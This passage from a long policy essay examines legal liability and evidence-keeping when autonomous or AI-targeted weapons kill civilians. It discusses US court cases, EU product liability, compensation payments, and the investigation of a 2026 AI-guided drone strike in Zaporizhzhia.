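The defence depends largely on how detailed the government's specifications were. The court gave the example of an air conditioner whose cooling capacity is specified but whose construction is not. The maker can add a safety feature and still fulfil the contract, so victims can sue if it didn't. Target-recognition software may often be similar. Suppose a contract requires a drone to identify fuel trucks correctly in 97% of cases, and the company trains it only on pictures from deserts, where there are no buses. *Boyle* probably would not protect the company, because the Pentagon never chose those pictures. If the company had instead warned that the drone confused buses with trucks, and the Pentagon had approved that version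 anyway, the defence would succeed.

In the second case, neither the company nor the government pays the victims. The company is protected because the government accepted the risk, and sovereign immunity protects the government. A cautious manufacturer will therefore want the Pentagon to approve as much of the design as possible.

Makers have a second defence, from *Koohi*. The families had also sued the companies behind the ship's Aegis system, and the judges dismissed those claims too. They reasoned that Congress wanted nobody to owe a duty of care to the people at whom the military directs force, and that this should include weapons suppliers. This went much further than *Boyle*, because it would protect even a manufacturer that departed from its specifications.

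The U.S. Supreme Court weakened that second defence in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, and a wounded soldier, Winston Hencely, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The lower courts held that the combat exception implicitly protected contractors too, but the Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. The majority wrote that the exception protects the government's own decisions about combat, so a contractor can benefit only if its conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own. Fluor had allegedly broken the army's instructions.

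A company that delivered a drone with hidden faults would be in much the same position as Fluor. But it could argue that the military took the decisive step when a commander chose to attack on that road, whereas Hencely was an American soldier whom nobody in his own army had targeted. It is therefore unsettled whether *Koohi* still protects weapon makers from foreign victims. Those victims would also need an American court willing to hear the claim, and perhaps to apply Iraqi or Afghan law.

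Secrecy can defeat a claim that gets past these defences. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Relatives sued the makers of the Phalanx gun, which had failed to stop the missiles. In 1992 an appeals court dismissed the case because a trial would have exposed military secrets about how the gun worked. A suit over a classifier would need the training data, the test results and the target profiles, which the Pentagon would guard at least as closely.

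### The Abu Ghraib verdict

For a while, one case suggested that foreign victims could win a lawsuit against an American military contractor. Three Iraqis said they had suffered beatings, sexual abuse and forced nudity at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003 and 2004. They sued CACI, which supplied interrogators there, arguing that its staff had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners before questioning. As Fortune (2024) reported, they did not allege that the interrogators had abused them personally. A jury awarded each of them $14 million in November 2024, and an appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026.

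That victory lasted five months. The claims rested on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that judges may not use it to allow modern human rights claims. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' last argument, that CACI's conduct resembled piracy, one of the few wrongs the statute still covers. On 28 August the appeals court rejected the argument and ordered the case dismissed, 18 years after the men first sued.

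Even while it stood, the verdict was a poor guide to a suit over a faulty weapon. The jury found that the company had joined a conspiracy to commit torture, which is forbidden everywhere. A manufacturer whose drone misidentifies a bus as a truck has not joined a conspiracy. The victims would have to rely on ordinary rules about negligence and defective products, which *Cisco* did not change. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs had no such claims left when their case reached the jury. According to Just Security, they began with 20 claims, some under state law, and had two left by then.

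### European law on AI and defective products

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a victim of a targeting system can't rely on the Act's rules about testing, records and human oversight.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more promising. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and has no general exception for weapons. An injured person must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. If the company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

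It is uncertain how much this would help someone in a war zone. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges would have to decide what safety a bystander may expect from a machine built to kill. The company could blame the army for using the weapon in the wrong place. Lawyers would also argue over whether European law applies to an explosion in Sudan or Iraq. Suppliers have done well in related cases. In October 2026, for example, a Dutch appeal court rejected claims against the chemical company Melchemie and others over Iraqi mustard gas attacks.

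### Claims between governments

International law traditionally treats an injury to a foreigner as a wrong against that person's state, so the right to claim compensation belongs to the state. In May 1989, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, over Flight 655. In its filing, the United States pointed out that it had immediately announced that it intended to compensate the families.

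The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranians on board. They received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The remaining $70 million went towards unrelated financial disputes between the two countries. The United States expressed deep regret but admitted no liability, and Iran dropped its case.

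The families thus got compensation through their government after losing in *Koohi*, but only because Iran chose to sue, had a treaty that arguably gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction, and was willing to settle. A government can also trade such a claim for something it wants more. Iran would find it harder to sue over Minab, because the aviation treaties it used in 1989 do not protect schools, and the United States has since ended the friendship treaty on which Iran also relied.

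### Payments without liability

Armies often give money to victims while denying that they owe it. American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan made condolence payments, typically up to $2,500 for a death. These payments are meant to express sympathy and require no finding of fault. The military decides how much to pay, and the amounts vary greatly.

| Attack | Payment | Legal liability accepted |
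|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | $150,000 or $300,000 per Iranian victim, from the United States | No |
| Fuel tankers near Kunduz, 2009 | About $5,000 per family, from Germany | No |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | About $6,000 per death, from the United States | No |
| Razzo family homes in Mosul, 2015 | $15,000 offered by the United States and refused; about €1 million from the Netherlands | No |
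| Hawija, 2015 | Nothing to individuals; about €10 million for community projects | No |

Basim Razzo lost his wife, daughter, brother and nephew in the Mosul attack, in which Dutch aircraft hit two homes that the coalition had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters. His case shows how little the amount of compensation depends on the harm. In March 2026 the Dutch government also apologised and offered compensation for a second mistaken strike in Mosul, which killed seven civilians in university housing in 2016. In *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*, Prakken d'Oliveira blames incorrect American intelligence for that attack.

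The Dutch government refuses to do the same for Hawija, although parliament asked it to look into individual payments. Defence minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026) gave the reasons in August, in *Antwoord van minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (Defensie)*. She said that the government considers the attack lawful, that paying individuals would lead victims of future lawful attacks to expect money too, and that it is now almost impossible to establish who suffered what. The last difficulty is real, but the government partly caused it by not publicly confirming its role until 2019.

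In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such payments. The full amount would cover 500 deaths a year at $6,000 each, or twelve at the average rate of the Iran Air settlement.

### What a suit can add

A civil claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt and proof of the mental element. In the Chora case, for example, Dutch prosecutors saw no reason to investigate war crimes, but the families won their civil claim because the state could be liable without anyone having committed a crime. The defence minister stressed afterwards that the court had not found any war crimes.

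A suit can also force a government to explain itself. In the inquiries into the Kunduz hospital and the Kabul drone strike, the public saw what the Pentagon chose to release, whereas a judge can order documents and draw conclusions if the government doesn't produce them. After Chora, the Dutch defence ministry began improving how it archives missions. A judge's power is more limited when an ally owns the evidence, as in the Hawija case.

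A lawsuit could also bring victims money, which criminal courts seldom provide. At the average rate of the 1996 settlement, unadjusted for inflation, compensation for 156 deaths at Minab would be about $39 million. That is less than the price of twenty-five Tomahawks, so it would not stop a war, but the same sum would pay for many analysts to review photographs of targets.

The most important legal change would be to let victims of a mistaken attack sue the state that carried it out, and to require that state to show why it believed the target was military. In the United States, Congress would have to narrow the exceptions that block lawsuits over combat and over harm in foreign countries. Without a change of this kind, no one could enforce a war tort in an American court. Making manufacturers liable would help less, because they do not choose where to attack and the government can shield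 them by approving their designs.

To address the worry in *Koohi* about cautious sailors, Congress could exclude decisions made in minutes under apparent attack, as on the Vincennes, and begin with planned strikes, where caution does little harm. It could also postpone hearings until the fighting ends, fix the amounts in advance and let judges see secret evidence in private. But Congress seems unlikely to agree soon, given how little it has authorised for condolence payments.

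Such a law would probably still not help the families in the colonel's marsh, because the state could show that the colonel had good reason to think the area was empty. The families would need a rule that also covers lawful attacks, the kind of rule the Dutch government fears in the Hawija case.

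## Whether investigators can trace a death to a decision

Investigators must establish what the weapon did and who made which decisions before anyone can discipline, sue or convict the right person. They can question the crew after an attack by a crewed aircraft, but after an attack by an autonomous weapon they have to rely on wreckage, files and the people who prepared the mission. The enemy may be holding some of these.

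### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone called a Molniya, built like a model aeroplane, hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports the conclusions of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team. They concluded that operators programmed the drone to fly to this station and that, once close, it picked its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building.

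The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. In the wrecks, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a computer the size of a bank card that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could open the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code listing the kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

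The recognition code is much better evidence than the missing antenna. Drones that are guided by fibre-optic cable or fly to fixed coordinates also lack an antenna, but a drone flying to coordinates would have no use for recognition code. The code shows what the drone could attack, but the experts had to infer what it was aiming at on that flight.

### What remains unknown

Ukrainian prosecutors do not seem to have published a forensic report. Officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in them were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. Outsiders can be fairly sure that Russia has such drones, but they depend on Ukrainian officials' account of the fatal one.

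Even the place of the explosion is slightly uncertain. On the day, the regional governor said that the drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. Later accounts said it hit a wall nearby. The location bears on what went wrong. If the drone was still following its terrain pictures when it hit the wall, it may not have selected a target yet, and these people died because it steered badly. If it had already locked on to a tank and flew towards it through a building, the fault lay in how the software pursued targets.

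It is also unclear whether the drone was strictly autonomous. A person had selected the petrol station, and if the software allowed an attack only there, the drone chose only an aim point within that target. The Pentagon might well class it as semi-autonomous in that case. If it would have attacked any propane tank it passed, it was autonomous. The area limit in the drone's settings would show which was the case, but no published account gives it.

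### Who might answer for the deaths

Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators chose a category of target, not these three people. But on the Ukrainian account, somebody also selected a particular petrol station in a city, and deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime regardless of who dies. The planner's best defence would be that the station supplied fuel to the Ukrainian army, which could make it a lawful target. If the planner had no evidence of that, the machine's part in the attack is a weak excuse.

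The next person who might be held responsible is the commander who authorised the attack. Local air-defence officers told Kramer that Russia has been trying out autonomous drones on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres in Zaporizhzhia. The news site Regionews reported that a drone struck a petrol station there on 21 June and injured one person, and DSnews reported that an attack on a petrol station in the city on 9 July killed one person. Neither outlet described how the weapons found their targets. A series of such attacks would still help a prosecutor prove that petrol stations were hit deliberately.

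Developers decided that propane tanks should be among the targets. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had learned to track objects "in virtual reality", which raises the question of whether anyone had tested it among real walls. Nvidia is a poor candidate for blame because it says it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot trace each one through resellers.

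From all this, investigators can learn which roles were involved but not who held them. The International Criminal Court could try a Russian officer, because Ukraine joined the court in 2025. In 2024, the court's judges issued warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on the power grid. To bring a similar case here, prosecutors would need to know which unit launched the drone and who approved the station as a target. The documents that would show this are in Russia. Meanwhile, the families need to show only that the attack was Russian to file a claim with the Register of Damage for Ukraine in The Hague, which records losses from Russian attacks but does not pay compensation itself.

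### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine reportedly used fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Around mid-2024, a unit sent ten small four-rotor drones to an area near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. The drones flew a programmed route, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they searched for targets and attacked without an operator.

The public learned of Ukraine's test of fully autonomous drones on 10 June 2026, and only because a manufacturer disclosed it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist at the Ukrainian embassy's press event in London, according to Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there is "no connection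 to the drone at all" and no video to watch. Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test* (2026) reports that a later reconnaissance flight found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a wrecked truck.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed, which seems right because Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has a reason to advertise what they can do. Even if the story is entirely true, the reconnaissance could establish only that people were dead afterwards, not which drone killed whom, what the rest of the ten drones attacked, or whether one of the soldiers was wounded or had his hands up. Kokhanovskyy also said the drones would kill everything they saw. If so, whether the attack was lawful depends almost entirely on who was in the area, and therefore on what the officer who chose the area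 knew about it.

### Jamming and the missing record

A pilot flying a drone by radio uses two signals. One carries commands to the drone, and the other carries the camera's picture back to a screen, where the pilot's equipment can record it. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. The pilot cannot call off the attack once the commands stop getting through. Losing the picture ends the recording and leaves the pilot unable to judge the target. If the only other copy of the video is on the drone, the explosion will probably destroy it, because it is stored a few centimetres from the explosives.

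Jamming also pushes armies towards drones that need no link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists avoiding jamming among the reasons Russia and Ukraine were developing them. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* notes that a drone without an antenna gives defenders no channel to jam or take over. For an investigator, such a drone is no different from one that is permanently jammed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that on these missions nobody can verify what the drone saw or targeted, even after the strike, and that only what people entered before launch can still matter for liability.

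He overstates this slightly, because some drones fail to explode and some computers survive. A drone could also send one short message just before impact, giving its position, the kind of target and the software's confidence score. That might take 1,600 bits, whereas live video needs about two million bits per second. A short, slow signal gets through jamming much more easily than video. But any transmission helps the enemy detect the drone, so armies will resist even this.

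### Evidence stored before launch

The table lists what an investigator would want to see in the Zaporizhzhia case and shows whether the launching unit could have kept a copy of each item before the drone left.

| Evidence | What it would show | Copy possible before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Whether the developers already knew of a fault in it | Yes |
| Mission settings | Which station someone chose, and the route | Yes |
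| Target classes | Whether the drone could attack tanks, cars or people | Yes |
| Area and time limits | Whether it could attack a tank anywhere else | Yes |
| Test results | How often it hit walls in built-up streets | Yes |
| Approvals | Who allowed the attack, and what they had read | Yes |
| Sensor data | What the camera saw and what the drone was aiming at | No |

All the records except the sensor data can survive the weapon's destruction if somebody saved them. A court judges commanders by what they knew and decided when they launched the weapon, and the saved files show that. The sensor data would mainly help engineers explain why the drone went wrong. Investigators can recover some of that information from street cameras, phone videos and the position of the crater.

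The US Senate's draft defence bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, but that record is the evidence most likely to be destroyed. A legal duty to keep the six other kinds of evidence would cost less and work more often.

Investigators can't use saved files if they can't tell which drone the files belong to. Six drones flew together that morning, perhaps with different settings. Each would need a serial number stamped on several parts tough enough to survive. That seems feasible. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence published markings showing that a Jetson Orin computer in a Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025.

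### Logs and signatures

An army that keeps its own files can edit them after a disaster. One protection is to compute a hash of each file, a short string of characters derived from its contents, and deposit it with an outside body before launch. Changing a single digit of the file would change the hash, so the body could later tell whether the army had handed over the original. The body could not work out the contents from the hash. A short file, such as a list of five target classes, needs random characters added before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise guess the list and check the guess against the hash.

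A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the file after depositing it. It does not prove that the file was accurate, or that the drone was carrying that version of the software. An army might also deposit nothing for a flight it wanted to hide. Numbering the weapons at the factory would help reveal such omissions. If a brigade received drones 1 to 500 and has none left, but the outside body has hashes for only 499 flights, the brigade has to account for the missing one.

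Digital signatures would tie each approval to an officer's own key. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a broader scheme for all kinds of AI systems, in which an independent registry would link each system to an identified person or organisation and signed legal instruments would set what it may do. They list defence use among the design's limits and testing the design in practice as an open question. A drone without a communications link could not check a registry in flight, so it would have to carry its permissions on board.

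Signatures are easy to collect but can easily be made worthless. If a sergeant signs for forty drones with a captain's login, the file will look complete but name the wrong person. The signed record should therefore include what the signatory had on the screen, such as the test report and the latest picture of the area. It should also name the people who chose the target classes and the deadline, or the last and most junior signatory will get the blame. Investigators would also need those entries to check whether a commander followed limits like those set by Carey's map areas.

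### Test records and outside access

Old test results can prove that somebody knew of a danger. In GZERO Media's March 2025 interview *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an expert describes software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the people who saw the mistake decided to leave the final confirmation to a human. If another unit later removed that confirmation and the software killed someone on its own side, the commander could not easily claim that nobody had foreseen the danger, as long as the test record still existed.

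This gives armies and companies a reason to delete such records or to test less. Requiring them to keep test results will not be enough without a penalty for gaps. In the Chora case, Dutch judges imposed such a penalty by ruling against a government that could not produce its evidence. Similarly, if a weapon has no test results for city streets, their absence should count against whoever sent it into a city.

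Someone outside the chain of command must then be able to read the files. In *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026), Rosenquist wants governments to agree on an authority to investigate such incidents. In the Zaporizhzhia case, neither side can investigate alone because Ukraine has the wreck and Russia has the approval records. Additional Protocol I created a suitable body, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but it needs the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

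Outsiders are more likely to get access to the files where a government investigates its own forces under pressure from courts or parliament. The Pentagon's silence over Minab shows that even such a government will not grant access voluntarily. So the files should go to an inspector or a court whenever a strike may have killed civilians, without waiting for the commander to release them.

A company abroad may hold some of the evidence. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation to engineer an autonomous kamikaze* (2026) reports that a Russian group used Claude Code, an AI coding tool from the American company Anthropic, to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones. The group may have had no connection to the Molniya, but a supplier in Anthropic's position could have traces of how a weapon was designed that the weapon maker's own government would never hand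 over.

### Secrecy and capture

Armies have good reasons to keep target profiles secret. An enemy who knows that a drone looks for cylindrical white tanks can repaint the tanks or put up decoys. Armies can deposit hashes of the files without revealing the profiles, and judges can examine the files themselves in private. The need for secrecy therefore justifies keeping evidence from the public for a time, but not from every investigator. Access is harder to arrange when the evidence belongs to an ally, as the Dutch government says it does in the case of Hawija. Coalition partners would have to agree on access before they fly together.

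Capture is a more serious worry for anything the drone carries. Ukraine learned as much as it did because Russia had left the computer unencrypted, which Russia will probably not do again. The drone can encrypt its log with a public key, which locks data but cannot unlock it, while the key that unlocks it stays at home. Someone who finds the wreck then cannot read the log. The software is harder to protect because the drone has to be able to run it.

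Encryption of this kind protects the army from its enemy, but it also keeps evidence from the victims. If only the army can unlock the log, a recovered computer will no longer help a Ukrainian prosecutor. The drone could encrypt a second copy with the key of an independent inspector, who would open it only after a suspected unlawful attack. Armies at war would probably not accept this for weapons that fall into enemy hands every day. They have less reason to refuse it for the copies that stay at base.

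### Models that nobody can explain

Even with complete logs, an investigator may not be able to tell why the software classified one shape as a tank and another as a wall, and therefore why people died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls many of these weapons black boxes and says that nobody can fully predict or explain their choices beforehand.

A court rarely needs that kind of explanation. A doctor can be liable for prescribing a drug that trials had shown to harm patients like this one, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Investigators can treat a weapon similarly by running its saved software again. Suppose they simulate 1,000 approaches to the Zaporizhzhia station and the drone hits the wall in 120 of them. Even without knowing why, they would know that the risk was about one in eight and that modest testing would have revealed it. They could then ask who had seen such tests, or who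 had decided not to run any. The answer might support a finding of carelessness or recklessness, though it would not prove intent.

Rerunning works less well for some weapons. If the software keeps learning in use, the unit has to save a copy before every flight. If drones in a swarm influence one another, the result can depend on messages exchanged a fraction of a second apart, and a simulation may never reproduce it. The six drones in Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so each probably acted alone. If an army cannot save or rerun a weapon's software, the objection still applies and is a good reason not to use that weapon near civilians.

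### A field test of the records

No army seems to have published a trial of whether such records let outsiders find the right person. Such a trial could use unarmed drones on a test range. Officers would plan and approve the missions as usual, but under jamming, and the organisers would destroy most of the onboard computers afterwards. The organisers would also plant errors, such as an outdated map, a target class added without permission, a borrowed login and an edited file. A separate team would then try to determine from the surviving records and the remains of the drones what went wrong and whose decision it was.

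The trial would have to show that this team does clearly better than one with only the army's ordinary paperwork. It should count wrong accusations separately from unsolved cases, because naming an innocent officer is worse than naming nobody. If sixty flights produced no wrong accusations, the true rate could still be about 5%, so a convincing trial needs several hundred flights. Giving half of the teams the sensor data would show how much an investigation loses when fire destroys that data.

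Another group should play the enemy and try to learn something useful from the captured drones. The organisers would also have to time the officers' record-keeping, since a unit under fire will stop filling in records that take ten minutes for each launch.
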